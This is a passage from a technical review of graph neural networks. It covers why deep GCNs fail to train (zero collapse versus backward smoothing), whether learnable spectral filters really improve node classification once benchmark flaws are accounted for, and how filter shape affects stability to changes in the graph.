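Eight more datasets showed the same trend. Park and colleagues call the cause zero collapse. With Glorot initialisation, ReLU halves the squared size of the features in every layer, so only about $5 \times 10^{-20}$ of their original size remains after 128 layers.

Training computes gradients by sending error signals backwards through the layers. These signals shrink in the same way, because ReLU blocks them wherever its input was negative, about half the time. The gradients in the early layers therefore become extremely small, a problem known as vanishing gradients. He initialisation counteracts this, but Park and colleagues found that PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, defaults to Glorot initialisation, as did the code for many papers on oversmoothing.

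This explains why the measures fall, but not yet why accuracy falls. Zhang and colleagues note that GNNs often lose accuracy with as few as ten layers. At that depth, the halving still leaves the features at about 3% of their original size, which seems too large for the shrinkage alone to stop training. The absolute measures also can't show whether aggregation removed the *relative* differences between nodes before the features became tiny.

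### Starting from identical features

Park and colleagues tested whether oversmoothing makes learning impossible by giving every node the features of the first node and leaving the labels unchanged. If it did, a network that starts with these identical features should fail. They used validation accuracy to choose the depth and whether to include residual connections and normalisation. GATs and perceptrons failed, as expected, but GCNs kept at least 91.3% of their accuracy with the original features on all five datasets and exceeded it on Chameleon.

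The spectral description explains the difference. Row averaging leaves a constant signal constant, so a GAT given identical features has nothing to distinguish the nodes. The weights in the GCN's matrix $S$ depend on the degrees, so $S$ turns $(1, 1, 1)$ into about $(0.91, 1.15, 0.91)$ on the three-node path with self-loops. A constant signal generally contains many of the patterns of $S$, and Wang and Zhang proved that a linear filter can produce any single output from such a signal if no frequency is missing or repeated. More layers allow polynomials of higher degree, which may be why accuracy with identical features tended to rise with depth on Cora and Pubmed.

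Park and colleagues conclude that GCNs can escape oversmoothing. But identical features are the limit for a GAT, whereas a GCN's features become proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$, so a fair test would start from that pattern. Aggregation leaves it unchanged, the weights are the same at every node, and ReLU preserves positive factors. Without biases, every node's class scores are therefore positive multiples of the same vector, and the network assigns all nodes to the same class. Once a GCN's features have fully reached this pattern, adding more layers without biases cannot help it recover.

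### Networks with a thousand layers

Park and colleagues then trained GCNs on eight datasets with two standard techniques for making deep networks easier to train. Residual connections give the error signal a path around the weights and the activation. Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean over the nodes and divides by its standard deviation, so the features cannot shrink to zero. The networks had from 1 to 1,024 layers, except on two large graphs, where memory limited the depth to 64 and 512 layers.

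Each remedy reduced the loss of accuracy with depth, and the two together kept accuracy stable up to the greatest depths tested. Park and colleagues published these accuracies as curves, without a table. The combination was also more consistent than three methods designed to counter oversmoothing, including DropEdge, which deletes random edges during training, and PairNorm, which keeps the total distance between nodes constant.

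The deep networks were stable, but accuracy was still highest at a small depth on many datasets. Accuracy improved with more layers on Squirrel, Chameleon and the large citation graph ogbn-arxiv.

These results show that the failure of deep GCNs is avoidable, but they don't rule out smoothing as a cause, because both remedies also counteract it. Residual connections can limit the total amount of smoothing, and subtracting the mean removes the constant pattern that row averaging converges to.

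### What the eigenvalues do to gradients

Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, also blame vanishing gradients, but they give aggregation a larger part. Their analysis concerns a layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Training multiplies error signals by one Jacobian per layer. For a linear GCN layer, the singular values of the Jacobian are all the products

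$$|\mu_i|\, s_j,$$

where $\mu_i$ is an eigenvalue of the propagation matrix and $s_j$ a singular value of the weight matrix. A perceptron has the same formula with every $\mu_i$ equal to 1. Since no $|\mu_i|$ exceeds 1, aggregation can only make gradients smaller.

It shrinks some of them more than others, though. If the weights preserve lengths, an error signal that follows the smoothest pattern arrives at full strength, while signals that follow other patterns fade as they do in the forward direction.

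Arroyo and colleagues then consider contractive layers, which bring any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor. If the activation maps zero to zero, repeated contraction sends all features to zero, and the Dirichlet energy also goes to zero. They offer this as a more practical explanation of oversmoothing than convergence to a smooth pattern. However, a GCN layer is guaranteed to contract only if its weight matrix has a spectral norm below 1, and then the features would shrink to zero even without a graph. Random Glorot matrices have a spectral norm close to 2, so the theorem does not cover the networks in which Park and colleagues observed zero collapse.

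Keriven objects to this argument and names the paper by Arroyo and colleagues. He writes that they assume contraction and so choose a case in which the features vanish, and "a zero signal is of course constant". The objection is right about the proof, and it also applies to any experiment that measures only absolute differences. The abstract of the published version links vanishing gradients to "feature collapse" instead of "over-smoothing", the term used in the preprint.

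Their remedy does not depend on that argument. They update the features by

$$X' = \Lambda X + B\,F(X),$$

where $F$ is any message-passing layer and $\Lambda$ and $B$ are fixed matrices (here $\Lambda$ does not contain graph frequencies). With the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ close to 1 and those of $B$ much smaller, this is a residual connection whose strength the designer controls. On Cora, accuracy then did not deteriorate with depth, and it was higher than with an ordinary residual connection.

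On two tasks that predict properties of peptides, they combined the update with aggregation over several hops. Setting the eigenvalues near 1 raised the average precision on one task from 61.4% to 69.0%, or to 72.1% with more features per node. On the other task, it raised the error from 25.8 to 29.0, or to 27.0 with more features.

### Smoothing in the backward direction

Keriven agrees that deep GNNs fail in training, but he attributes the failure to aggregation. Large enough weights could prevent oversmoothing and would lower the loss. Training does not reach them, he argues, because aggregation also smooths the error signals during backpropagation, an idea that Park and Kim had introduced for linear networks in 2024.

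Let $F^{(k)}$ be the aggregated features that enter layer $k$, and let $B^{(k)}$ be the error signal there, with one row per node. It holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's values $Z^{(k)}$ just before the activation. The gradient for the layer's weights is $F^{(k)\top}B^{(k)}$, and the error signal obeys

$$B^{(k)} = \sigma'(Z^{(k)}) \odot \big(P^\top B^{(k+1)} W^{(k+1)\top}\big),$$

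where $P$ averages over neighbours, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The argument has four steps.

1. After many layers, forward smoothing has made the features nearly the same at every node. The slopes $\sigma'(Z^{(k)})$ are then nearly the same too, so the error signal passes through the late layers as it would through a linear network.
2. Each of these layers multiplies the error signal by $P^\top$. This keeps its sum over the nodes but redistributes it, until each node holds a share of the total in proportion to its degree. The individual errors are lost.
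3. The last layer receives nearly the same features $v$ at every node, so its gradient is approximately $v$ times the *total* error. Once training has brought this gradient to zero, the total error must be close to zero, provided $v$ is not.
4. The middle layers receive only shares of that total, so their error signal is close to zero, and the early layers get theirs from the middle ones. In the late layers, the features are still constant across nodes, and the gradient again depends only on the total.

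The whole network is then near a stationary point, where all gradients are close to zero and training hardly moves the weights.

A graph with two nodes shows how averaging can cancel the errors before they reach the earlier layers. The nodes are joined by an edge, have self-loops, and have targets $+1$ and $-1$. A smoothed network outputs the same number $c$ for both, so the errors are $c-1$ and $c+1$. Training the last layer moves $c$ to 0. The errors are then $-1$ and $+1$, as large as if the network had ignored its input, but one step of averaging in the backward pass turns both into 0, so the earlier layers get no gradient.

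Backward smoothing differs from vanishing gradients. In Keriven's example with constant features, the error signal is perfectly smooth, yet every layer's gradient has size 1 at any depth. Learning stops only when the total error reaches zero.

#### Why a perceptron need not stall

Keriven also proved that a perceptron need not stop learning once its last layer is trained. In a simple version of his example, each node has two uncorrelated features $a$ and $b$ with variance 1, and the target is $a + b$. One layer of a deep linear perceptron passes on only $a$, and all other layers leave their input unchanged. The error is then $-b$. The last layer can only rescale $a$, which doesn't help predict $b$, so its gradient is zero. But the layer that dropped $b$ has a gradient of size 1, so training can repair it. The proof shows that this particular failure comes from aggregation, though deep perceptrons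 can still have bad stationary points of other kinds.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that forward smoothing occurs and that the slope of the activation changes gradually, as with tanh. The slope condition excludes ReLU because two almost equal features on either side of zero have slopes of 0 and 1. The spectral norms of the weights can be at most $|\mu_2|^{-0.38}$ for classification and $|\mu_2|^{-0.21}$ for regression. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles with $|\mu_2| = 0.917$, these limits are about 1.03 and 1.02.

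The required depth is also large. If no weight matrix has a norm above 1, the depth is roughly $2\log(1/\delta)/\log(1/|\mu_2|)$ layers for gradients of size $\delta$, ignoring constant factors. For $\delta = 0.01$, this gives about 106 layers on WikiCS and 650 on Pubmed, where $|\mu_2| = 0.986$. The theorem therefore does not explain why many GNNs already lose accuracy at ten layers.

#### The 100-layer comparison

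Keriven compared a 100-layer GNN with a 100-layer perceptron on WikiCS, using every node for training. He initialized the weights close to the identity matrix so that neither features nor gradients would vanish. The GNN's gradients soon became small while its loss was still high, and the perceptron reached a lower loss. Because this effect is stronger with squared loss, he had converted the classes to numbers and trained the networks to predict them by regression.

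Since the initial weights were chosen to avoid zero collapse, this is good evidence against Park and colleagues' conclusion that aggregation has only a marginal effect. The result was less clear on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, as the theory predicts for graphs with $|\mu_2|$ closer to 1. But the experiment measured only training loss on an artificial regression task, with a leaky ReLU that the theorem doesn't cover. Residual connections of suitable strength avoided the stationary points, although the loss still tended to level off above the perceptron's.

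### How to separate the causes

The two accounts can both be true because they describe different networks. With ReLU and Glorot weights, features and gradients shrink to zero whether or not there is a graph. Better initial weights prevent this, but backward smoothing can still stall the training of a very deep network, especially on a graph with a wide spectral gap. In both accounts, suitable weights exist but training fails to reach them. They differ on how much aggregation contributes to this failure at the depths people use.

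Existing results suggest that the number of weight matrices matters at least as much as the number of hops. One such result is Wu and colleagues' comparison of networks with and without trained weights in every layer. Kelesis (2025) found in *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing* that oversmoothing grows with the number of weight matrices and the number of hops. Spreading many hops over a few trained layers made some deep networks better than shallow ones.

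A cleaner experiment would remove zero collapse without changing smoothing. After each layer, the network would divide all features by one common number to keep their overall size constant. Unlike batch normalisation, this leaves the relative differences between nodes unchanged. The network would have no residual connections and would aggregate with the matrix $(1-a)I + aP$, whose response is $1 - a\lambda$. The number of trained layers would stay fixed while $a$ varied from 0 (a perceptron) to 1 (full averaging).

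If Park and colleagues are right, deep networks should train about as well at $a = 1$ as at small positive values of $a$. If Keriven is right, training loss should stall as $a$ grows, and the stall should begin at smaller $a$ on graphs with a wider gap. Fitting only a final classifier to the repeatedly averaged features would test the older view. If that classifier stays accurate at values of $a$ where the deep network fails, smoothing has not destroyed the information and the failure comes from training.

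## Whether learnable filters classify nodes better

Strongly heterophilic labels are near the top of the frequency range, where a low-pass filter removes most of the signal. APPNP is a clear case. If it mixes in a fraction $\alpha$ of the original features at every step, its response approaches

$$g(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda)}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 1 at frequency 0, 0.1 at frequency 1 and 0.05 at frequency 2, so a pattern that alternates between neighbours ends up about twenty times weaker than a smooth pattern of the same initial size.

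Some fixed filters preserve high frequencies better. The response $1-\lambda$ keeps frequency 2 at full strength but flips its sign, which a trained classifier can undo. However, it also removes frequency 1, so it fails on graphs whose labels lie at that frequency. No fixed response suits every graph, and learnable filters let the response be chosen during training.

### Three learnable filters

GPR-GNN, the model of Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, learns one weight $\gamma_k$ for each hop:

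$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k S^k f_\theta(X), \qquad g(\tilde\lambda) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k (1-\tilde\lambda)^k.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a small neural network that processes each node separately, and $S$ includes self-loops. SGC and APPNP use the same sum with fixed weights.

GPR-GNN's weights can be negative. With $\gamma_0 = \frac12$ and $\gamma_1 = -\frac12$, the network subtracts the neighbourhood's features from the node's own, and the response is $\tilde\lambda/2$, a high-pass filter. Chien and colleagues proved that non-negative weights that add up to one always give a low-pass filter on a connected graph, unless all the weight is on hop 0. They also proved that weights of $(-\alpha)^k$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and enough hops, give a high-pass filter. As the number of hops grows, the response approaches $1/(1+\alpha(1-\tilde\lambda))$, which increases with frequency. For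 $\alpha = \frac12$, it rises from 0.67 at frequency 0 towards 2 at frequency 2.

On Texas, a heterophilic graph of 183 web pages, the learned weights alternated in sign and shrank in magnitude with distance, even though training started from random values. The spectral view predicts this kind of adaptation.

BernNet, from He, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BernNet*, uses Bernstein polynomials with non-negative coefficients:

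$$g(\lambda) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \theta_k \binom{K}{k}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^{K-k}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^{k}, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0.$$

Each term is a bump that peaks at frequency $2k/K$, so $\theta_k$ roughly sets the response there, which makes the coefficients easy to interpret. However, the number of propagation steps grows with $K^2$ instead of $K$.

Mingguo He and colleagues derive BernNet's non-negativity constraint from denoising. If a filter minimises the distance to the data plus a non-negative penalty at each frequency, its response lies between 0 and 1. BernNet cannot express every polynomial that is non-negative between 0 and 2, although they claim it can. For example, the response $(1-\lambda)^2$, which is two steps of propagation without self-loops, has the Bernstein coefficients 1, −1 and 1. Raising the degree does not help, because every Bernstein basis polynomial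 is positive strictly between 0 and 2, so a sum of them with non-negative coefficients is zero at frequency 1 only if all the coefficients are zero. BernNet can only approximate this response. With $K = 10$ and each $\theta_k$ set to the desired value at $2k/K$, the response at frequency 1 is 0.1 instead of 0.

The constraint also rules out filters that flip the sign of one pattern relative to another, such as the one that moves a feature from one end of the three-node path to the other. The constraint may help training, but a useful filter need not satisfy it.

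JacobiConv, introduced in *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks*, has no nonlinearities and relies on the universality theorem for linear filters. It gives each output $l$ its own filter:

$$Z_l = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \alpha_{kl}\, P_k^{a,b}(S)\,(XW)_l.$$

Here $S$ has no self-loops. The Jacobi polynomials start with $P_0(z) = 1$ and $P_1(z) = \frac{a-b}{2} + \frac{a+b+2}{2}z$, and a recurrence gives the rest. They are orthogonal under the weight $(1-z)^a(1+z)^b$, meaning the product of any two different polynomials and this weight integrates to zero from −1 to 1. The user tunes $a$ and $b$. Setting both to $-\frac12$ gives the Chebyshev polynomials up to scaling.

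### Why the basis matters for training

Without constraints on the coefficients, all polynomial bases of the same degree span the same filters. They differ in how quickly gradient descent finds the best coefficients. For squared loss and a single feature $x$ with fixed weights, the curvature of the loss is the matrix

$$H_{jk} = \sum_i g_j(\lambda_i)\, g_k(\lambda_i)\, \hat{x}_i^2,$$

where $g_j$ and $g_k$ are basis polynomials and $\hat{x}_i^2$ is the signal's energy at frequency $\lambda_i$. Training is slow if the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is much larger than the smallest.

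On the three-node path, the signal $(4,0,0)$ has energies 4, 8 and 4 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. For straight-line filters, the bases $\{1, \lambda\}$ and $\{1, 1-\lambda\}$ give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 16 \\ 16 & 24 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue ratio is 10.4 for the first basis and 2 for the second. With the best fixed step size, the slowest part of the error shrinks by about 18% per step in the first basis and by 67% in the second. Multiplying $1-\lambda$ by $\sqrt2$ makes the ratio 1, so a single step reaches the minimum.

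The ideal basis is therefore orthogonal when each frequency is weighted by the signal's energy there. Finding it exactly would require all the eigenvectors, so JacobiConv uses a flexible family of bases and tunes $a$ and $b$. The argument holds only near the minimum and only for the filter coefficients, not the weights $W$.

Wang and Zhang compared polynomial bases by training linear networks to reproduce known filters on 50 images. For a filter that removes the middle frequencies, the average squared error was 8.7 with powers of $1-\lambda$, 6.0 with Chebyshev polynomials, 0.16 with Bernstein polynomials and 0.016 with Jacobi polynomials. They chose the Jacobi parameters $a$ and $b$ to minimise the loss, so that basis also had more tuning than the others.

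The choice of basis made little difference to node classification on Cora, where accuracies ranged from 86.5% to 89.0%. On Squirrel, the same four bases scored 37.9%, 56.7%, 44.5% and 55.8%. Bases with the same expressive power can differ by 19 points, so a flexible filter may score poorly only because training didn't find a good response.

### Predicting failure from the labels

If filters matter because they match the labels, it should be possible to predict from the labels where a given filter fails. Chen, Ma and Wang (2022), in *When Does A Spectral Graph Neural Network Fail in Node Classification?*, proposed a measure for this. For two classes, they take the signal that is $+1$ on one class and $-1$ on the other, which they call the label difference. If $p_i$ is the share of its energy at frequency $\lambda_i$, the response efficiency of a filter is

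$$\frac{\sum_i g(\lambda_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i g(\lambda_i)}.$$

It is high if the filter responds most strongly where the label difference has most of its energy.

For filters that are linear in the frequency $\lambda$, the measure has a simple form. The frequencies of a graph with $n$ nodes and no self-loops add up to $n$, so if the label difference has average frequency $\bar\lambda$, the low-pass filter $1-\lambda/2$ has efficiency $(2-\bar\lambda)/n$ and the high-pass filter $\lambda/2$ has efficiency $\bar\lambda/n$. The low-pass filter matches better if $\bar\lambda < 1$, which corresponds roughly to $h > \frac12$. On the three-node path with labels $(+,-,+)$, $\bar\lambda$ is 1.94, so the low-pass filter has efficiency 0.02 and the high-pass filter 0.65.

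Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the prediction error that rises as efficiency falls, but it rarely rules anything out. The bound is about $0.42n$ minus a term that is at least about $n/2$ if the labels contain every frequency and the filter deletes no more than a few of them. The bound is then negative, so any squared error satisfies it.

Their experiments don't support the simple rule either. They report a homophily degree for each graph, which for two classes equals $1-\bar\lambda$, so a positive value should favour low-pass filters. On Texas the degree is 0.07, but a GCN scored 66.1% and a perceptron that ignores the graph scored 92.5%. On Squirrel it is −0.28, but the GCN scored 47.6% and the perceptron 34.9%. A likely reason is that a node's neighbours can indicate its class even when they belong to a different one, as they did on the CSBM with $h = 0.1$.

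As a remedy, Chen and colleagues sent different features through different trained filters. Their best version reached 59.1% on Squirrel, 7.5 points above the best of the other spectral networks they tested, but scored 1.8 points below the GCN on Cora.

### What the usual benchmarks measure

The case for learnable filters rests largely on comparisons like the following, which give accuracy in percent with 60% of the nodes used for training. The JacobiConv column comes from Wang and Zhang, and the others come from He and colleagues.

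| Dataset | Perceptron, no graph | GCN | GPR-GNN | BernNet | JacobiConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.0 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Texas | 91.5 | 77.4 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Cornell | 90.8 | 65.9 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 93.0 |
| Actor | 40.2 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 41.2 |
| Chameleon | 46.9 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| Squirrel | 31.0 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 57.4 |

The learnable filters clearly outperform the GCN on all five heterophilic graphs, but on Texas, Cornell and Actor a perceptron does nearly as well as they do. On those three graphs, a filter mainly has to learn to leave the features unchanged, and BernNet's learned response on Actor is indeed almost flat. Texas and Cornell are also very small. A 20% test set has about 37 nodes, so one node changes accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

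Chameleon and Squirrel are the only heterophilic graphs in the table where learnable filters clearly beat both the GCN and the perceptron. Even there, much of the gain may come from parts of the network other than the filter. Wang and Zhang report 40.6% accuracy for ChebNet on Squirrel, almost 17 points below JacobiConv. But when they used Chebyshev polynomials in JacobiConv's linear architecture, accuracy was 56.7%, nearly the same as JacobiConv's. ChebNet can also express polynomial filters, so more expressive filters do not explain the difference.

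Tuning is another problem. Wang and Zhang's baseline figures match those of He and colleagues down to the confidence intervals, so Wang and Zhang evidently compared a newly tuned model with older results. Chen and colleagues measured 50.9% accuracy for ChebNet on Squirrel, 10 points higher than He and colleagues reported and almost the same as BernNet's 51.4%.

### Duplicate nodes

Chameleon and Squirrel have a more serious flaw. *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily* (Platonov et al., 2023) showed that both graphs contain many duplicate nodes, which have the same neighbours and label. A random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Removing the duplicates reduces Chameleon from 2,277 nodes to 890 and Squirrel from 5,201 to 2,223.

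The difference between two duplicates is a pattern of frequency 1, as it is for two nodes that share their only neighbour. A filter whose response is close to zero at that frequency gives the two nodes almost the same output, so if one is in the training set, the network can copy its label to the other. Duplicates would also help to explain why Lu and colleagues found so few distinct eigenvalues on Chameleon and so many repeated ones at frequency 1.

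The same effect casts doubt on the most interesting filters that BernNet learned. On Chameleon and Squirrel the responses were comb-shaped, with several peaks and dips, and He and colleagues suggested that these graphs may need such filters. The comb they used in their image tests, $|\sin \pi\lambda|$, is zero at frequency 1. If the learned combs also dip there, they may be exploiting duplicates. Retraining BernNet on the cleaned graphs would show whether it still learns comb-shaped filters.

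### How much survives equal conditions

*Benchmarking Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest controlled comparison. It tested 27 filters from 35 models in a shared architecture on 22 datasets, including the smaller versions of Chameleon and Squirrel. On Squirrel, the Jacobi filter scored 34.9% and a fixed linear filter scored 36.4%. In the older comparison, JacobiConv had led the GCN by more than 10 points.

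The sceptics of the spectral view predicted this. But the data and the training both changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the old gain came from duplicates and how much from unequal tuning. The exact figures may also need revision, since Liao, Liu and Zhu have issued a corrigendum to the version of the benchmark published in September 2025.

Tuning alone can reverse the ranking of models. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024), Luo and colleagues retuned GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, with options such as residual connections and normalisation, and found that they matched or beat newer graph transformers on most of the datasets they tried. This shows that an untuned GCN is a poor baseline, but it doesn't test polynomial filters directly, because graph transformers are networks in which every node can attend to every other. Platonov and colleagues similarly found that standard message-passing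 networks generally did better than networks designed for heterophily on five new heterophilic graphs.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared their pair filters with five polynomial filters on cleaned data. They used only 2.5% of the nodes for training, which left four or five labelled nodes for the five classes in Texas. The figures are accuracies in percent, except on Questions, where they are areas under the ROC curve and random guessing gives 50. ChebNetII is a later variant of ChebNet.

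| Model | Texas | Chameleon | Squirrel | Roman Empire | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChebNet | 36.8 | 25.7 | 22.6 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| ChebNetII | 48.4 | 33.5 | 30.8 | 55.1 | 64.0 |
| GPR-GNN | 48.6 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| JacobiConv | 50.2 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 52.9 | 55.7 |
| BernNet | 52.1 | 29.5 | 25.9 | 55.3 | 65.4 |
| Pair filters (best version) | 57.1 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 56.3 | 77.1 |

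No polynomial filter is consistently the most accurate. JacobiConv, the best model on Squirrel in the older comparison, now scores close to 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing among five equally sized classes. The table does not include a GCN or a perceptron, so it cannot show whether learning the filter response improved accuracy.

The pair filters did best on all five graphs, as the complementary view predicts. But the model that implements them also contains an attention layer, and Wang and colleagues took the figures for the other five models from an earlier paper. ChebNet's score on Questions is worse than random guessing, which suggests that better training could have narrowed the gap. On Roman Empire, the best pair filter leads GPR-GNN by less than one point.

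None of the polynomial filters receives positional encodings, so unequal positional information does not affect comparisons among them. Many graph transformers use such encodings, and a fair comparison of these transformers with a tuned GCN would give the GCN the same ones.

The evidence favours the sceptics on accuracy. Most of the large gains appeared on graphs with duplicate nodes, or in comparisons with a GCN where a perceptron would have been the better baseline. The shape of the learned filters gives the spectral view more support, since GPR-GNN found alternating weights on Texas and BernNet found a nearly flat response on Actor. Yet on both graphs the learned filter was less than two points more accurate than a model that ignores the edges.

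### ChebNet on long-range tasks

High-degree filters may be more useful when the answer depends on distant nodes. In *Return of ChebNet* (2025), Hariri and colleagues found that the original ChebNet was already competitive with message-passing networks and graph transformers on long-range benchmarks. A GCN needs $K$ layers, each with its own weights and nonlinearity, to reach as far as one ChebNet layer of degree $K$.

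They also found that high polynomial degrees make training unstable. A rough calculation shows one cause. At both ends of the rescaled spectrum, every Chebyshev polynomial equals $1$ or $-1$. If the $K+1$ coefficients are independent and random with equal variance, the typical response there is $\sqrt{K+1}$ times that of a single term. For $K = 10$, this is a factor of 3.3 per layer, or about 400 over five layers.

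Hariri and colleagues' solution, Stable-ChebNet, treats the layers as small steps of a dynamical system that neither amplifies nor damps the features. Antisymmetric weights are one way to get this property. Suppose the features change at the rate $\sum_k T_k X W_k$, where each $T_k$ is a Chebyshev polynomial of the rescaled Laplacian and $W_k^\top = -W_k$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|X\|^2 = 2\sum_k \mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top T_k X W_k\big) = 0,$$

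because each $X^\top T_k X$ is symmetric, and the trace of a symmetric matrix times an antisymmetric one is zero. The total size of the features stays constant whatever the degree.

Stable-ChebNet came close to the best published results on several benchmarks without positional encodings or changes to the graph. The sceptics can still attribute this to the number of hops. One could test this by comparing Stable-ChebNet with a message-passing network that combines the same $K$ hops in each layer and has the same stabilisation, but has its filter written in plain powers of $S$. Both networks could express the same filters, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from training.

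## Whether filter shape explains robustness to changes in the graph

Real graphs contain errors, such as missing links or similarities estimated from too little data, and sometimes an opponent alters the edges on purpose. In both cases a trained network keeps its response $g$, but the Laplacian that $g$ acts on changes. Robustness to small generic changes means that the output moves little, and most of the theory concerns this. Robustness to an adversary means that accuracy survives even if someone picks the most damaging edges, and a network can have the first kind without the second. (Sensitivity to changes in the node features is a separate quantity that also appears in generalisation theory.)

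### How a changed edge reaches the output

The plain Laplacian of the three-node path has frequencies 0, 1 and 3, with patterns $(1,1,1)$, $(1,0,-1)$ and $(1,-2,1)$. Joining the two end nodes turns the path into a triangle. Only the second pattern has different values at the end nodes, so the new edge moves that pattern's frequency from 1 to 3 and leaves the other two unchanged. The filter's output changes by $g(3)-g(1)$ times the signal's component along the second pattern. For the signal $(4,0,0)$ and the low-pass response $1/(1+\lambda)$, the change is $(-0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The response $(\lambda-2)^2$ equals 1 at both $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=3$, so its output stays the same for every signal.

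For a small change $\Delta = L' - L$ on any graph, the part of the filter that links patterns $i$ and $j$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{g(\lambda_i)-g(\lambda_j)}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\; u_i^\top \Delta\, u_j,$$

with the slope $g'(\lambda_i)$ in place of the fraction if the frequencies are equal. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, derive this expression on the way to their bounds. Only the fraction depends on the filter, and it is the steepness of the response between two frequencies.

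### Changes in proportion to the graph

Gama and colleagues consider changes of the form $L' = L + EL + LE$, where the size $\varepsilon$ of the matrix $E$ measures the relative change. If $E$ is diagonal, for example, strong edges change more than weak ones. A frequency $\lambda$ with unit eigenvector $u$ moves by $2\lambda\,u^\top E u$ to first order, so high frequencies can move furthest. If all edge weights grow by 1%, a frequency of 0.1 moves by 0.001 and a frequency of 10 moves by 0.1.

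A stable filter must therefore be flatter at high frequencies. The integral Lipschitz condition requires

$$|\lambda\, g'(\lambda)| \le C$$

for all $\lambda$. A shift of $\varepsilon\lambda$ then changes the response by at most about $C\varepsilon$ at every frequency.

The trade-off is a loss of detail at high frequencies. With $C = 1$, the response can rise from 0 to 1 only if the frequency grows by a factor of at least $e \approx 2.7$. A rise that starts at 0.1 can finish by about 0.27, but one that starts at 10 cannot finish before about 27. *Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as a cut-off frequency beyond which the filter is nearly flat, and a smaller $C$ lowers the cut-off. The filter can still let high frequencies through, but it must respond almost equally to neighbouring ones.

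This trade-off is much milder for the normalised Laplacian, whose frequencies are at most 2. On this range, every polynomial satisfies the condition for some finite $C$, and the response $1-\lambda$ has $C = 2$. The example of growing edge weights also no longer applies, because multiplying all weights by the same number leaves the normalised Laplacian unchanged.

For responses that never exceed 1 in size, Gama and colleagues prove that

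$$\|g(L') - g(L)\| \le 2C\,(1 + \delta\sqrt n)\,\varepsilon + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

after the best matching of the two graphs' nodes. The number $\delta$ measures how far the eigenvectors of $E$ are from those of $L$, and it is at most 8. On a graph the size of Cora, with $\delta = 8$, the first term is about $835\,C\varepsilon$. Two such filters can never differ by more than 2, so with $C=1$ the bound is informative only for changes below about 0.24%. For a network with several layers, the bound also grows with the number of layers $T$ and the number of features per layer $F$, by a factor of $T F^{T-1}$. Three layers of 64 features give a factor of about 12,000.

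Changing only a few edges can still be a large relative change. Suppose a single edge joins two large, densely connected communities. Adding a second edge between them roughly doubles the spectral gap. Since $E$ can move a frequency by at most $2\varepsilon\lambda$, this requires an $\varepsilon$ of about ½. The theory is better suited to noisy edge weights than to new connections across a bottleneck.

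#### A test with film ratings

Gama and colleagues tested the condition on a graph of 1,582 films, each linked to the ten films with the most similar ratings. The networks predicted how a user would rate *Star Wars* from the user's other ratings. Two of the networks had the same architecture, with 64 features and filters of the same degree, but training penalised large values of $|\lambda g'(\lambda)|$ in only one of them. The researchers then rebuilt the graph from smaller samples of ratings, which made the similarities less accurate. The penalised network's output changed about a tenth as much as the other's.

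This is good evidence for the spectral view, because both networks combine the same hops, so hop count cannot distinguish them. However, the bounds were far above the measured changes, so they predicted which network would be more stable but not how stable.

#### A filter designed for stability

The condition can also guide the choice of a fixed filter. *Stable Filters for Generative Modeling of Graph Signals* (Schmidt and Mateos, 2026) studies models that generate graph signals through a random process. The process includes a filter with response $h(\lambda)$, which multiplies each component by $e^{h(\lambda)}$ over one unit of time. The usual choice is heat diffusion, $h(\lambda) = -\kappa\lambda$. Schmidt and Mateos instead choose the polynomial that minimises the largest value of $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ while keeping the Dirichlet energy of the result within a limit $\eta$, which requires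 $\lambda e^{2h(\lambda)} \le \eta$.

For $\eta = 0.1$, heat diffusion needs $\kappa \approx 1.84$, so $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ reaches 3.7 at $\lambda = 2$. The curve that is 0 up to $\lambda = \eta$ and $\frac12\ln(\eta/\lambda)$ beyond it satisfies the same limit while keeping $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ to at most ½, though a polynomial can only approximate this curve. In tests on synthetic signals and brain scans, the designed filters were more stable than heat diffusion, and the generated signals were as good or better.

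### What nonlinearities recover

Gama and colleagues argue that neural networks avoid the trade-off between stability and detail. *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same case on the grounds that a nonlinearity spreads high-frequency content over the whole spectrum, so the next filter can process it at low frequencies, where fine distinctions are stable.

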